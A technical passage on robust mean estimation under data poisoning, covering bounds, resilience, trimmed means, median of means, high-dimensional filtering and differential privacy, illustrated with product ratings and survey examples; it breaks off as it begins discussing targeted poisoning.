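The standard deviation of 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 is about 1.62, which gives a bound of 0.81 on how far deleting one item can move the mean. The true maximum is 0.6, and the range bound is 0.8.

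The variance bound is smaller than the range bound, ηR, when

σ < R√(η(1 − η))

For η = 1%, the variance bound is tighter than the range bound when the standard deviation is below about a tenth of the range. If exam scores from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 5, deleting 1% of them can move the average by at most 0.50 points, while the range bound is 1 point. Star ratings are usually too spread out for the variance bound to help. If the kettle's 1,020 clean ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the attacker deletes 20, the variance bound is 0.17 stars and the range bound is 0.08.

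The University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025) proves a similar bound with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Its steps give σ√η/(1 − η), which is almost the same for small η but 41% larger when the attacker deletes half the items. The bound is tighter when the tails are thinner. *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (2019) shows that a limit on the fourth moment makes the bound proportional to η^(3/4) instead of η^(1/2). For a bell curve with σ = 1, deleting the top 1% moves the mean by 0.027, while the general variance bound allows a shift of 0.10.

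The variance bound also covers insertions if we apply it to the observed data, because deleting the inserted values recovers the clean data. Suppose 990 honest answers average 4 minutes with a standard deviation of 1 minute, and an attacker inserts ten answers of 1,000 minutes. The observed average is 13.96 minutes and the observed standard deviation is about 99. The bound implies that the clean mean is within 9.96 minutes of the observed average, which is almost exactly how far the attacker moved it.

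This limit is too wide to be useful, but it shows that the attacker can't move the mean far without increasing the observed variance. If the observed standard deviation is only 1 minute and at most 1% of the answers are fake, the clean mean must be within about 0.10 minutes of the observed one.

### Resilience

Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, turn the effect of deletions into a condition on the data. A dataset S with mean μ is *resilient* with bound ρ and share η if

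|mean of T − μ| ≤ ρ

for every subset T that contains at least a share 1 − η of S. (They also allow μ to be a point near the mean.) In other words, no deletion of up to a share η of the items moves the mean by more than ρ.

Deleting one item (η = 20%) from 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 gives a mean of 3, 3.25, 3.75 or 4. The largest shift from the original mean of 3.4 is 0.6, so the dataset is resilient with ρ = 0.6. A known range R guarantees resilience with ρ = ηR, and a known standard deviation σ guarantees it with ρ = σ√(η/(1 − η)).

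Resilience is equivalent to having thin tails. The mean rises most when the attacker deletes the lowest items and falls most when the attacker deletes the highest. In the proof of the variance bound, the means of the deleted and remaining items satisfied ηu + (1 − η)v = 0. Therefore v is at most ρ in size exactly when u is at most

ρ(1 − η)/η

A dataset is resilient with bound ρ if and only if the average of its highest fraction η of items and the average of its lowest fraction η are both within ρ(1 − η)/η of the overall mean (ignoring rounding to whole items). In the example with five ratings, η is 1/5 and ρ is 0.6, so this distance is 0.6 · 4 = 2.4. The lowest fifth is the single rating of 1, which is 2.4 below the mean. For vectors, the same condition must hold in every direction.

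The plain average is vulnerable even when the clean data is resilient. The 1,000 honest boiling times may be very resilient, but one fake answer of 1,000,000 still raises the average to about 1,003. Resilience does make another estimator possible.

### Finding the honest mean by overlap

Suppose the attacker inserts fakes that make up a share η < 1/2 of the N observed items, so the clean set S has (1 − η)N items. Assume S is resilient with bound ρ to deleting a share η/(1 − η) of its items. The estimator searches the observed data for any subset S′ of the same size that meets the same resilience condition, and returns its mean, μ′. Such a subset exists because S is one.

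Each set leaves out ηN of the observed items, so S and S′ have at least (1 − 2η)N items in common. Call the common items T. As a share of S, T makes up at least

(1 − 2η)/(1 − η) = 1 − η/(1 − η)

Since S is resilient, the mean of T is within ρ of the clean mean μ. Since S′ is resilient and has the same size, the mean of T is also within ρ of μ′. Therefore

|μ′ − μ| ≤ 2ρ

If 20 of 1,000 observed answers are fake, S and S′ each have 980 items and share at least 960. Deleting at most 20 of the 980 items in either set, or 2.04%, leaves only the shared items.

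Tolerance of insertions therefore depends on stability under deletions. The chosen subset may contain all 20 fakes, but even without identifying them, we know that deleting them would move its mean by at most ρ. The subset may also leave out 20 honest answers, but deleting those from the clean set moves the clean mean by at most ρ.

Conversely, if deleting a few honest answers would move their mean a lot, an observer can't tell whether those answers are genuine. For example, if 980 answers are 4 minutes and 20 are 11.07 minutes, the honest mean is 4.14 minutes if the 20 are genuine and 4 minutes if they are fake.

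For η = 1% and a clean standard deviation of 1, the variance bound gives ρ = 0.101, so the estimator's error is at most 0.20. Clipping has a smaller maximum error, 0.14, if its center is right. For a large sample from a bell curve, ρ is about 0.027, so the estimator's error is at most 0.054. For single numbers in a known range R, the overlap bound is 2ηR/(1 − η), more than twice the plain average's ηR, so the estimator offers no better guarantee than the plain average.

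If the attacker replaces items instead of inserting them, the clean set must be resilient to losing a share 2η of its items, because the attacker has already removed some clean items before the search begins. The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* (2025) gives an error bound of 2ρ for this case, but the steps in its proof add up to 3ρ. The 2ρ bound holds if the estimator returns the point around which the chosen subset is resilient, which may differ slightly from the subset's mean.

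Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, make the same argument for probability distributions. If the total variation distance between two distributions is at most η, deleting a share η from each and rescaling can produce the same third distribution. If both original distributions are resilient, their means are within ρ of the third distribution's mean and so within 2ρ of each other. Bahng and Zhang (2026), in *Lecture 15*, call the bounded-variance case the fundamental lemma of robust mean estimation.

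If half the observed items are fake, S and S′ may not overlap at all. An attacker could post a copy of every honest answer with 100 minutes added, and nobody could tell which half was honest. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, if the honest values are resilient enough, it is still possible to produce a short list of candidates with at least one near the honest mean. When a quarter of the items are honest, their method needs at most eight candidates. Bahng and Zhang add that a single trusted item can be enough to choose among them.

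### Why resilience matters more in many dimensions

Suppose a questionnaire has d yes-or-no questions, with yes recorded as 1 and no as 0. Each completed form is then a corner of a cube in d dimensions. The cube's diameter is √d, so if 1% of the forms are fake, the range bound is 0.01√d. This is 0.1 for 100 questions and 1 for 10,000.

Resilience need not weaken as d grows. When a deletion shifts the average, we can measure every form along the direction of the shift, which turns each form into a single number. The length of the shift is the change in the average of these numbers, so the variance bound applies. If honest people answer each question independently, with yes and no equally likely, the numbers have a standard deviation of 1/2 in every direction, however many questions there are. Deleting 1% of the forms therefore moves the average by at most about 0.05. (This assumes far more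 forms than questions, so that the sample's variance is close to the population's in every direction.)

The result depends on the answers being independent. If half the respondents answered yes to everything and the other half no to everything, the standard deviation along the cube's main diagonal would be √d/2. The limit on the shift would then grow as √d, like the range bound.

With independent answers, an attacker can considerably distort the plain average without submitting any form that is unusually far from the center. Suppose there are 10,000 questions and 1% of the forms answer yes to all of them. The center of the cube has 1/2 in every position and is exactly 50 from every corner, so the fake forms are no farther out than the honest ones. Together, they move the average by 0.5. Clipping each form's distance from the center would not stop them, because a limit below 50 would affect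 the honest forms just as much. *Lecture 3* from the University of Washington shows that discarding distant points fails in the same way for bell-curve data, with an error that can grow as η√d.

The overlap method limits the error to about 0.10 in this example because it measures how the forms vary together. The fakes all lie in the same direction from the center and increase the variance in that direction from 0.25 to about 25.

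Searching every large subset would take impossibly long. *Lecture 3* also cites a proof that, under a conjecture called the SSE hypothesis, even certifying that a dataset is resilient is computationally hard in some cases. Practical methods use the variance instead. Bahng and Zhang describe a *filter* that finds the direction with the largest variance, deletes items that are extreme in that direction, and repeats until no direction has too much variance. If there are enough clean data and their standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, the error is then at most a constant times σ√η in any number of dimensions.

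Steinhardt and colleagues show that resilience and bounded variance are closely related. If deleting any half or fewer of a dataset's items moves its mean by at most ρ, then some subset containing at least half the items has a standard deviation of at most about 17ρ in every direction. The factor of 17 doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

*The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) analyzes fast methods that repeatedly reduce the weights of suspicious items. These methods require the means and variances of large subsets to be stable, whereas resilience concerns only the means. If the variance is the same in every direction, or varies across directions in a known way, the methods benefit from thinner tails without having to know how thin the tails are. If the pattern of variance is unknown, the limit on their error still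 includes a term proportional to √η, even when thinner tails would allow a slow search to do better. The paper cites evidence that perhaps no fast method can avoid this term for distributions known only to have bounded higher moments.

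## Can any estimator do better than the plain average?

For values in a known range, no estimator can do much better than the plain average in the worst case. The best estimator can at most halve the plain average's largest error when an attacker inserts items, and none can reduce it when the attacker replaces items. Without a known range, other estimators do far better if the genuine values don't vary too much.

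### Two clean datasets that look the same

Suppose an attacker inserts k items into n clean ones, where k is at most n. Here are two possible clean datasets and an attack on each:

- All n clean items equal a, and the attacker inserts k items equal to b.
- n − k clean items equal a and k equal b, and the attacker inserts k items equal to a.

Both attacks produce the same observed data, with n items at a and k at b, so any estimator gives the same answer in both cases. The clean means are a and a + kR/n, so the answer is off by at least kR/(2n) in at least one case.

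For 980 honest ratings of the kettle and 20 fakes, this limit is 20 · 4/1,960, or about 0.041 stars. The plain average can be wrong by kR/(n + k), which is 0.08 stars in this example and less than twice the limit for any n and k.

### The midpoint estimator

The midpoint estimator reaches the limit and is easy to build. Deleting the k smallest observed values gives the highest possible clean mean, and deleting the k largest gives the lowest. The estimator returns the number halfway between them.

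If one of the ratings 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 is fake, the mean of the four real ratings is between 3 (if a 5 is fake) and 4 (if the 1 is fake). The midpoint, 3.5, is at most 0.5 from that mean, while the plain average of all five ratings, 3.4, could be off by 0.6.

In general, the two means differ by

(sum of the k largest − sum of the k smallest)/n ≤ kR/n

so the midpoint is wrong by at most kR/(2n). Both ends of the interval are possible clean means, so no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error for the same observed data.

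If the kettle's 20 lowest ratings are five 1s and fifteen 2s, as in the earlier example, and its 20 highest are all 5s, the clean mean is between 4.184 and 4.25. The midpoint, 4.217, is off by at most 0.033, while the plain average, 4.2, can be off by up to 0.05.

If the attacker removes k items instead, the clean data are the observed data plus k missing values that could be anywhere in the range. The best estimate sets each missing value to the middle of the range. For the kettle, this means adding twenty 3s, which gives 4,260/1,020 = 4.176.

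If the attacker replaces k items, however, no estimator has a smaller worst-case error than the plain average, which is never wrong by more than kR/n. Suppose the observed data include k items at a and k at b. The attacker may have changed k items from a to b, so that the clean data had 2k items at a, or changed k items from b to a, so that the clean data had 2k at b. These clean means differ by 2kR/n, so any estimate is wrong by at least kR/n in one of the two cases.

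| Attack on the kettle's ratings | Plain average, worst error | Best possible worst error |
|---|---|---|
| Insert 20 into 980 | 0.080 | 0.041 |
| Remove 20 from 1,020 | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Replace 20 of 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

To use the midpoint, the shop also needs an upper limit on the number of fakes, which it doesn't need for the plain average. For star ratings, the gain is at most a few hundredths of a star.

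### The same interval for a whole population

The economists Horowitz and Manski (1995) derived the corresponding interval for populations in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. They assume a known upper limit η on the share of errors and ask what can be inferred about the honest distribution from the observed one. An earlier version, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992), gives the bounds in full.

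If errors occur independently of the honest values, the honest mean lies between the mean of the lowest 1 − η of the observed distribution and the mean of the highest 1 − η. These bounds are the population version of deleting the k largest or k smallest items. If errors can depend on the honest values, as when an attacker chooses which items to overwrite, the interval is wider because the overwritten values, a share η of the total, could have been anywhere in the range. Its width is at most 2ηR, which matches the result for replacements.

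For independent errors, the interval is finite even if the values have no known range, as long as the observed distribution has a mean. Horowitz and Manski explain that this is consistent with one fake being able to move an average arbitrarily far, because the two results hold different things fixed. In the usual theory of robustness, the honest data are fixed and the attack can be anything, including enormous values, whereas the interval is calculated from fixed observed data and allows for every honest distribution that could have produced them. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) notes that the interval is finite for any error rate below 100%, even if most of the data are fake.

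A finite interval can still be too wide to be useful. Suppose 1,000 boiling times average 4 minutes, and someone adds a fake answer of 1,000,000 minutes. If the shop allows for one fake, the interval runs from 4 to about 1,004 minutes, with a midpoint of 504.

Horowitz and Manski conclude that researchers should report the interval instead of a single estimate. They also argue that an analyst who relies on a breakdown point has already assumed a limit on the error rate, since a breakdown point of 50% is reassuring only if you believe that fewer than half the data are wrong. But a single estimate makes more sense if we know something about how much honest values vary, because we can then rule out most of the interval.

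### When only the variance is known

Suppose the honest values have no known range, but their standard deviation is at most σ. Again, we can find two cases that look the same:

- Every honest value is 0, and the attacker makes a share η of the observed values equal to σ/√η.
- The attacker does nothing, and the honest values are 0 with probability 1 − η and σ/√η with probability η.

The honest mean is 0 in one case and η · σ/√η = σ√η in the other. The variance in the second case is σ²(1 − η), which is within the limit. Every estimator is therefore wrong by at least σ√η/2 in one of the two cases, and collecting more data doesn't help.

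Suppose 990 boiling times are 4 minutes and ten are 14 minutes. If σ is 1 minute and up to 1% of the answers may be fake, the honest mean could be 4 (if the ten are fake) or 4.1 (if they are real), so no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.05 minutes. Clipping around the right center guarantees an error of at most 0.14 minutes, about 2.8 times this limit.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, give a version of the argument that applies to any honest distribution. The attacker lowers every value in the top η/2 of the distribution to the value where that part begins. The result looks like an honest sample from a population without the extreme tail, so no estimator can recover what the tail contributed to the mean. They also prove that, apart from constant factors, no attack can make a good estimator's error larger than the error from cutting off a tail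 like this or the error it would have on unaltered data, whichever is larger.

### The median

The median is the middle value in sorted order. Inserting k items moves the middle by at most k/2 places, however extreme the inserted values are. If 1% of the observed values were inserted, the median of the original values lies between the 49.5th and 50.5th percentiles of the observed values.

The distance between these points depends on how closely the values are packed around the middle. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, each is about 0.0125σ from the center. Kamath gives a general guarantee that the median of n bell-curve values is usually within a constant times σ(1/√n + η) of the true mean, even if the attacker reads the data and replaces the items. Apart from the constant, no estimator can do better for a bell curve.

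A bell curve is symmetric, so its median equals its mean. In other distributions, the two can differ by up to one standard deviation, σ. If slightly more than half the values are 0 and the rest are 2σ, the median is 0 and the mean is almost σ, so using the median to estimate the mean gives an error of almost σ even when there are no fakes.

The median can also be a poor choice for bounded data, despite its high breakdown point. Suppose 505 customers give the kettle 5 stars and 495 give it 1 star. Changing six of the 5s to 1s moves the median from 5 to 1 but lowers the average by only 0.024.

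### The trimmed mean

A trimmed mean drops the same number of values from each end and averages the rest. Suppose 95 readings from a sensor are 10 and five are 1,000. The plain mean is

(95 · 10 + 5 · 1,000)/100 = 59.5

A 5% trimmed mean drops the five lowest and five highest readings. The remaining 90 are all 10, so the trimmed mean is 10. It fails if more than five fake readings are at the same end. With six readings of 1,000, one remains after trimming and the trimmed mean is 21.

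The trimmed mean's answer of 10 is right only if the five high readings are fake. If they are genuine, the honest mean is 59.5 and the trimmed mean is wrong by 49.5. The midpoint estimator, allowing for five inserted fakes, gives about 36 and is wrong by at most about 26. However, the standard deviation would be about 216 if all five readings were genuine, so someone who knows that honest readings vary by only a few units can rule out that case and trust the trimmed mean.

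An attacker can also choose fakes that are not extreme enough to be dropped. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that this does only limited damage in a slightly different version of the trimmed mean. It clips extreme values instead of dropping them, and it uses separate data to decide where to clip:

1. Split the data into two halves of h items each.
2. Choose an upper limit η on the poison fraction and an acceptable probability of failure δ. Set γ = 8η + 12 ln(4/δ)/h.
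3. Sort one half. The lower cut-off is the value a share γ of the way up the list, and the upper cut-off is the value a share γ from the top.
4. Clip the values in the other half to these cut-offs and average them.

If the honest values are independent draws from a distribution with standard deviation σ, the result is within 10σ√γ of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. The statistician doesn't need to know σ or roughly where the center is.

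The proof returns to the range bound. Since γ is at least 8η, the attacker controls at most a quarter as many items as lie beyond each cut-off in the sorted half. The attacker therefore can't move the cut-offs far, and each usually stays within σ√(2/γ) of the true mean. In the other half, at most a share 2η of the items are fake, and after clipping each can differ from the value it replaced by at most the distance between the cut-offs. The fakes can therefore move the average by at most

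2η · 2σ√(2/γ) ≤ 0.71σ√γ

The rest of the error comes from clipping honest values and from random sampling.

The constants in this guarantee are large. For 10,000 items, η = 1% and δ = 5%, γ is about 0.09 and the guaranteed error is 3σ, while the lower limit for every estimator is 0.05σ. The theorem is still useful because it shows that, in a large sample, the guaranteed error is proportional to √η. The lower limit is too, so no estimator can improve on the guarantee by more than a constant factor.

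de Juan and Mazuelas describe the best possible error under finite variance as a sum of two terms, √(ln(2/δ)/n) for sampling and √η for poison, multiplied by σ and a constant. For η = 1% and δ = 5%, the terms are equal at about 370 items. Beyond that, collecting more data brings little improvement.

The trimmed mean improves without any change to the procedure if honest values have thin tails. If the tails are as thin as a bell curve's, the poison term falls from √η to η√ln(1/η). When η is 1%, this is a drop from 0.10 to 0.021.

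*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) applies Lugosi and Mendelson's estimator to Q-learning, in which a program learns how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. Each observed reward has a fixed probability η of being arbitrary, so the program estimates the average reward for each action in each situation with this method. Because the estimator's guarantee can fail in rare cases, the program also rejects estimates outside a plausible range that shrinks as data accumulate. Corruption adds an error proportional to √η, and Maity and Mitra prove that no method can avoid an error of this size.

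### The median of means

The median of means, which dates from the 1980s, splits the data at random into equal blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. Each fake can affect only one block, so if there are more than twice as many blocks as fakes, most blocks contain no fakes.

In the earlier example, 95 readings are 10 and five are 1,000. With 20 blocks of five, at most five blocks contain a 1,000. The other blocks all average 10, so the median of the block averages is 10. With five blocks of 20, each block might contain one 1,000. Every block would then average 59.5, so the median would also be 59.5.

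With one item per block, this method is the ordinary median, and with a single block it is the plain mean. Block sizes in between have some of the advantages of both. Averages of several values are usually more symmetric than the values themselves, so their median is closer to the true mean.

The median of means is useful even without an attacker. If we know only the variance of honest data, the bound on the plain mean's error grows like 1/√δ as the allowed probability of failure, δ, shrinks. The bound for the median of means grows like √ln(1/δ), as Kamath explains. When δ is one in 1,000, these factors are about 32 and 2.6, ignoring constants.

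In October 2025, de Juan and Mazuelas worked out when the median of means is also the best possible defense against an attacker, apart from constant factors. The answer depends on the honest distribution and on the number of blocks:

- If the variance is finite, the median of means achieves the best possible rate, √η, with up to 40% of the data corrupted. The number of blocks should be between 2 and 2.5 times the number of fakes, or larger if the chosen δ requires it. For 10,000 items, 100 fakes and δ = 5%, their formula gives 369 blocks at the higher setting, each with about 27 items.
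- If the variance is infinite but a slightly lower moment is finite, the method still achieves the best possible rate with the same number of blocks.
- If the distribution is symmetric and not too sparse around its center, the error is proportional to η, again the best possible. Bell curves are an example, and so are some heavy-tailed distributions. The number of blocks should be a fixed share of the number of items.
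- If the tails are thin but the distribution may be skewed, the error can't be better than η^(2/3) for any number of blocks. The trimmed mean does better.

A rough calculation explains the power of 2/3. Let each block contain m items. The average of a block has a standard deviation of σ/√m, and skewness puts its median about σ/m away from its mean, ignoring constants. Fakes spoil up to a share ηm of the blocks, which moves the median of the block averages by about ηm · σ/√m = ησ√m. Larger blocks reduce the error from skewness but let the attacker do more damage. The two errors are equal when m = η^(−2/3), and both are then about ση^(2/3). For η = 1%, each block has about 22 items and each error is about 0.046σ.

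The user therefore needs some idea of the distribution to choose the number of blocks. The choice that works for every distribution with finite variance gives an error proportional to √η even when the data follow a bell curve. For a large bell-curve sample with 1% fakes, the bound of de Juan and Mazuelas allows a shift of about 0.20σ with blocks of 40 items and 0.025σ with blocks of one.

The table compares the poison terms for η = 1%, in standard deviations and without constant factors. The median-of-means entries use the best number of blocks for each row.

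| Honest values | Best possible | Median | Trimmed mean | Median of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | 0.10 | about 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Thin tails, possibly skewed | 0.021 | about 1 | 0.021 | 0.046 |
| Bell curve | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.010 |

### Why one coordinate at a time is not enough

When each item is a list of d numbers, we could apply a good one-dimensional estimator, such as the median, to each coordinate separately, but an attacker can use the same fakes to shift every coordinate. Suppose honest data follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and 1% of the observed items are fakes with huge values in all coordinates. Each coordinate's median moves by about 0.0127, so the whole estimate moves by about 0.0127√d, which is 0.13 for 100 coordinates and 1.27 for 10,000.

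The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the items. Kamath cites a proof that its error can also grow as η√d.

Other estimators avoid this growth by checking every direction, not just the coordinate axes. One is the *Tukey median*, the deepest point in the data. A point's depth is the smallest number of items that any flat boundary through it leaves on one side. For bell-curve data, the Tukey median's poison error is proportional to η in any number of dimensions, but computing this median is NP-hard.

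Lugosi and Mendelson extend their trimmed mean in a similar way. For each direction, they project the data onto a line, calculate a clipped average there, and rule out every candidate estimate whose projection is too far from that average. They can then use any candidate that no direction rules out. If the standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, the poison adds an error proportional to σ√η, whatever d is. But there are infinitely many directions to check, and a straightforward implementation takes time that grows exponentially with d.

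Until 2016, every known method either took exponential time or had an error that grew with a power of the dimension. In 1997 Peter Huber, a founder of the field, complained that recently proposed methods seemed unable to handle even a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns (quoted in Kamath).

### Filtering on the direction of largest variance

Two groups of researchers found fast methods in 2016. Their methods take the link between shifts and variance that we saw for single numbers and apply it in every direction.

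Suppose the fakes make up a share η of the data, and their mean is a distance s from the honest mean. They move the overall mean by Δ = ηs. In the direction of that shift, the gap between the two groups adds η(1 − η)s² to the variance, which equals

(1 − η)Δ²/η

This explains why the 1% of fakes in the questionnaire example added about 25 to the variance when they moved the mean by 0.5. If the observed variance in every direction is close to what it would be without the fakes, they can't have moved the mean far, and we can use the plain mean without identifying them.

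Kamath describes a filter for bell-curve data with variance 1 in every direction:

1. Calculate the mean and find the direction in which the data have the largest variance.
2. If that variance is at most 1 plus a constant times η ln(1/η), return the mean.
3. Otherwise, project every item onto a line in that direction. Find a distance from the mean beyond which there are many more items than a bell curve would produce.
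4. Delete the items beyond that distance and start again.

Each round deletes more fakes than honest items, so the filter can't discard much honest data before it stops. When it stops, the remaining excess variance is about η ln(1/η). The formula above then gives a remaining shift of about √(η · η ln(1/η)), or η√ln(1/η). For η = 1%, this is 0.021, ignoring constants.

In the questionnaire example, distance from the center did not separate the fake forms from the honest ones. But if we project all the forms onto the line from "no to everything" to "yes to everything", the fakes lie 100 of the honest forms' standard deviations from the center. The filter finds this line because the fakes increase the variance along it, and they are then easy to remove.

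The threshold in step 2 works because we know how much variance honest data should have. The filter described earlier needs only an upper limit on that variance, but its poison error is proportional to √η.

### Accuracy and computation in 2026

The table shows the poison error of several methods in 100 dimensions with η = 1%, again without constant factors. "Bounded variance" means a variance of at most 1 in every direction, and the bell curve has a known variance of 1 in every direction.

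| Method | Honest data | Poison error | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each coordinate | Bell curve | η√d = 0.10 | Fast |
| Tukey median | Bell curve | η = 0.01 | NP-hard |
| Filter | Bell curve | η√ln(1/η) = 0.021 | Polynomial time |
| Filter | Bounded variance | √η = 0.10 | Polynomial time |
| Multivariate trimmed mean | Bounded variance | √η = 0.10 | Exponential time |
| Shrinking toward a rough center | Bounded variance | √(dη) = 1.0 | Proportional to the size of the data |

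The last row is the multivariate version of the estimators that Catão and colleagues study. It reduces each item's influence according to its total distance from the center, so it can't detect fakes that are unusual in only one direction. According to the paper, its guarantee is still the best known for a method whose running time is proportional to nd, the number of values in the dataset.

The reweighting methods that Oliveira and colleagues analyzed in November 2026 start by giving every item the same weight. Each step uses one standard calculation to find the direction with the largest weighted variance, then reduces the weights of items far out in that direction. A cap on each item's weight prevents the methods from removing more than a chosen share of the total.

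When the variance follows a known pattern across directions, four such methods reach the best possible accuracy, up to constant factors. This requires the share of the weight they may remove to be slightly above the poison fraction and below one third. Earlier work showed that with a larger share, such methods can settle on weights arbitrarily far from the best ones, and the four methods also failed above one third in simulations. The ordinary median in one dimension tolerates a poison fraction of almost one half.

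The methods differ in how quickly they approach their final accuracy. For three of them, the upper bound on the remaining error is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of steps, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. The other method, which is new, needs only four times as many because its bound is inversely proportional to the square root. But each of its steps requires solving a larger optimization problem, and the user has to know roughly how much the honest data vary.

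*Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise* (Peng, Prasadan and Neykov, 2026) examines how much it helps to know something about the mean in advance, such as that most of its coordinates are zero, if computing time is ignored. This knowledge can greatly reduce the sampling error, but the poison term remains proportional to σ√η unless the knowledge already confines the mean to a region smaller than that. If the noise is known to be symmetric, the poison term is only proportional to ση, as for a bell curve, even if the noise has heavy tails.

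## What does differential privacy add against poisoning?

For an average of values in a known range, differential privacy adds no protection beyond the direct bound of kR/n. It is more useful for complicated algorithms with no direct bound. But it can make poisoning easier if people randomize their own answers before sending them.

### Noise that hides one rating

Suppose a competitor knows every rating of the kettle except one. If the shop publishes the exact average, the competitor can work out the missing rating. Differential privacy prevents this by making the published number partly random. Two datasets are *neighbors* if they differ by one item. An algorithm has privacy parameter ε if, for any neighbors x and x′ and any set A of possible outputs,

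P(output from x is in A) ≤ e^ε · P(output from x′ is in A)

One item can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.11 when ε = 0.1, and by at most about 2.72 when ε = 1.

To meet this condition, Dwork and colleagues add noise from a *Laplace distribution*, whose density at y is proportional to e^(−|y|/λ), where λ is the scale of the noise. Moving the center of this distribution by a distance s changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(s/λ). If s is the sensitivity of the statistic, setting λ = s/ε therefore limits this factor to at most e^ε.

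Replacing one of the kettle's 1,000 ratings moves the average by at most 4/1,000, so for ε = 1 the noise scale is 0.004 stars. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 times the scale, about 0.006 stars, far smaller than the typical sampling error of 0.04.

The noise doesn't depend on the ratings, so it doesn't cancel any of the poisoning's effect. If 20 replacements raise the exact average by 0.08, they also raise the expected value of the published average by 0.08.

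### Replacing one item, or adding or removing one

Some researchers call two datasets neighbors if you can get one from the other by replacing one item, while others require adding or removing one item. Under the replacement definition, neighbors have the same size, so the shop can publish the number of ratings. The add-or-remove definition protects that number too, so the shop can't simply divide by it.

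Kulesza and colleagues found a more accurate method than adding separate noise to the sum and the count. They rescale each rating to a value v between 0 and 1, then total the values v and the shortfalls 1 − v separately. An extra rating adds v to one total and 1 − v to the other, so the combined change is exactly 1. Laplace noise with scale 1/ε on each total is therefore enough for ε-differential privacy. The two totals add up to the number of ratings, so the noisy total of values divided by the sum of both noisy totals estimates the rescaled average.

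In large datasets, the worst-case mean squared error of this method is about

2R²/(ε²n²)

This error equals that of ordinary Laplace noise when the size is public, so keeping the size secret adds almost no error. No method has a lower error when ε is small. A different noise distribution does when ε is larger, but the best achievable errors under the two definitions still match.

The choice of definition matters more when we count an attacker's changes. The calculations below use the replacement definition, so replacing one item counts as one step between neighboring datasets, not two.

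### What happens after k changes

Suppose an attacker makes k changes. We can go from the clean dataset to the poisoned one through a chain of datasets, changing one item at a time. Each step multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so

P(outcome on poisoned data) ≤ e^(kε) · P(outcome on clean data)

This property is called *group privacy*. For ε = 0.1 and five changes, the factor is 1.65, so an outcome with a 1% chance on clean data has at most a 1.65% chance on poisoned data. For ε = 1 and 20 changes, the factor is about 485 million, which gives no useful limit for an outcome with a 1% chance because no probability can exceed 100% anyway. The direct bound on the average is still 0.08 stars.

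Poisoning can make some results the full 485 million times as likely, though. Suppose the attacker changes twenty 1s to 5s, which raises the exact average by 0.08. On clean data, the published average reaches this new value only if the noise exceeds 20 times its scale, which has a probability of about one in a billion. On poisoned data, the probability is one half, which is 485 million times as large. The two datasets are easy to tell apart because the noise is so small, but their averages still differ by only 0.08 stars.

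To keep the factor e^(kε) no larger than e, the shop would need ε to be at most 1/k. The noise would then have a scale of at least kR/n, which is the largest shift the attacker could cause. For 20 fakes, the shop would add noise with a scale of at least 0.08 stars to hide a shift of at most 0.08 stars.

Group privacy does give a useful limit for the average if we also use the shape of the noise. On clean data, the published average differs from the exact one by more than t with probability e^(−tnε/R). After k changes, the probability of being more than t away from the clean average is therefore at most

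e^(kε − tnε/R)

This limit equals 1 at t = kR/n and falls quickly as t increases beyond that. For the kettle, it reaches 1% at t = 0.098, of which 0.08 comes from the poison and 0.018 from the noise. The part due to poison doesn't depend on ε, so this longer argument gives us the direct bound again.

### A limit that works for any private algorithm

Group privacy is more valuable when nobody knows how far k items can move the result. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used it to limit attacks on any private learning algorithm. They give the attacker a cost that measures how far the trained model is from the one the attacker wants. If the cost can't be negative, then

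expected cost after k changes ≥ e^(−kε) · expected cost on clean data

The proof uses the fact that the expected cost equals the area under the curve of P(cost > a), where a runs from zero upward. By group privacy, k changes can shrink each of these probabilities by a factor of at most e^(kε), so the area also shrinks by at most that factor.

To cut the expected cost by a factor of τ, an attacker must therefore change at least ln(τ)/ε items. A tenfold cut takes at least 24 changes when ε = 0.1 and at least three when ε = 1. These minimums don't depend on the size of the dataset or on how the algorithm works.

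Ma and colleagues also designed attacks to see how much protection private algorithms offer in practice. The attacker knew the training data, the algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the random numbers drawn. In the strongest attack, the attacker generally chose the items that seemed most useful to change, then adjusted them step by step to bring the expected result closer to the attacker's goal.

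On 317 artificial data points with ε = 0.1, one attack tried to push a classifier toward a chosen set of parameters. Changing ten points left an average cost of 3.43, while changing all of them reduced it to 1.20. The researchers also attacked two real datasets:

- In records of 310 orthopedic patients, the attacker tried to make a classifier with ε = 0.1 label ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. With enough changed records, the attack succeeded.
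- In data on 1,598 red wines, the attacker tried to make a model with ε = 1 predict a high score for one of the worst wines. Changing 100 wines, or 6.3%, greatly reduced the attacker's cost.

None of the attacks did as much damage as the theory allows, but the limit is very weak for this many changes. For 100 changes and ε = 0.1, it guarantees only that the cost can't fall below about 1/22,000 of its clean value. Ma and colleagues suggest that their attacks may have been too weak, or that the limit is loose because it ignores how each algorithm learns. Such details can matter a lot. For the average, the direct bound is still useful when k is large enough to make e^(kε) enormous.

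### When randomness itself helps

Adding noise to an average doesn't make it harder to poison, but a random choice can help when an attacker wants one particular prediction to be wrong. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. The learner sees a record of past tosses and must predict one more. The attacker knows the result of that toss and can alter a share η of the record.

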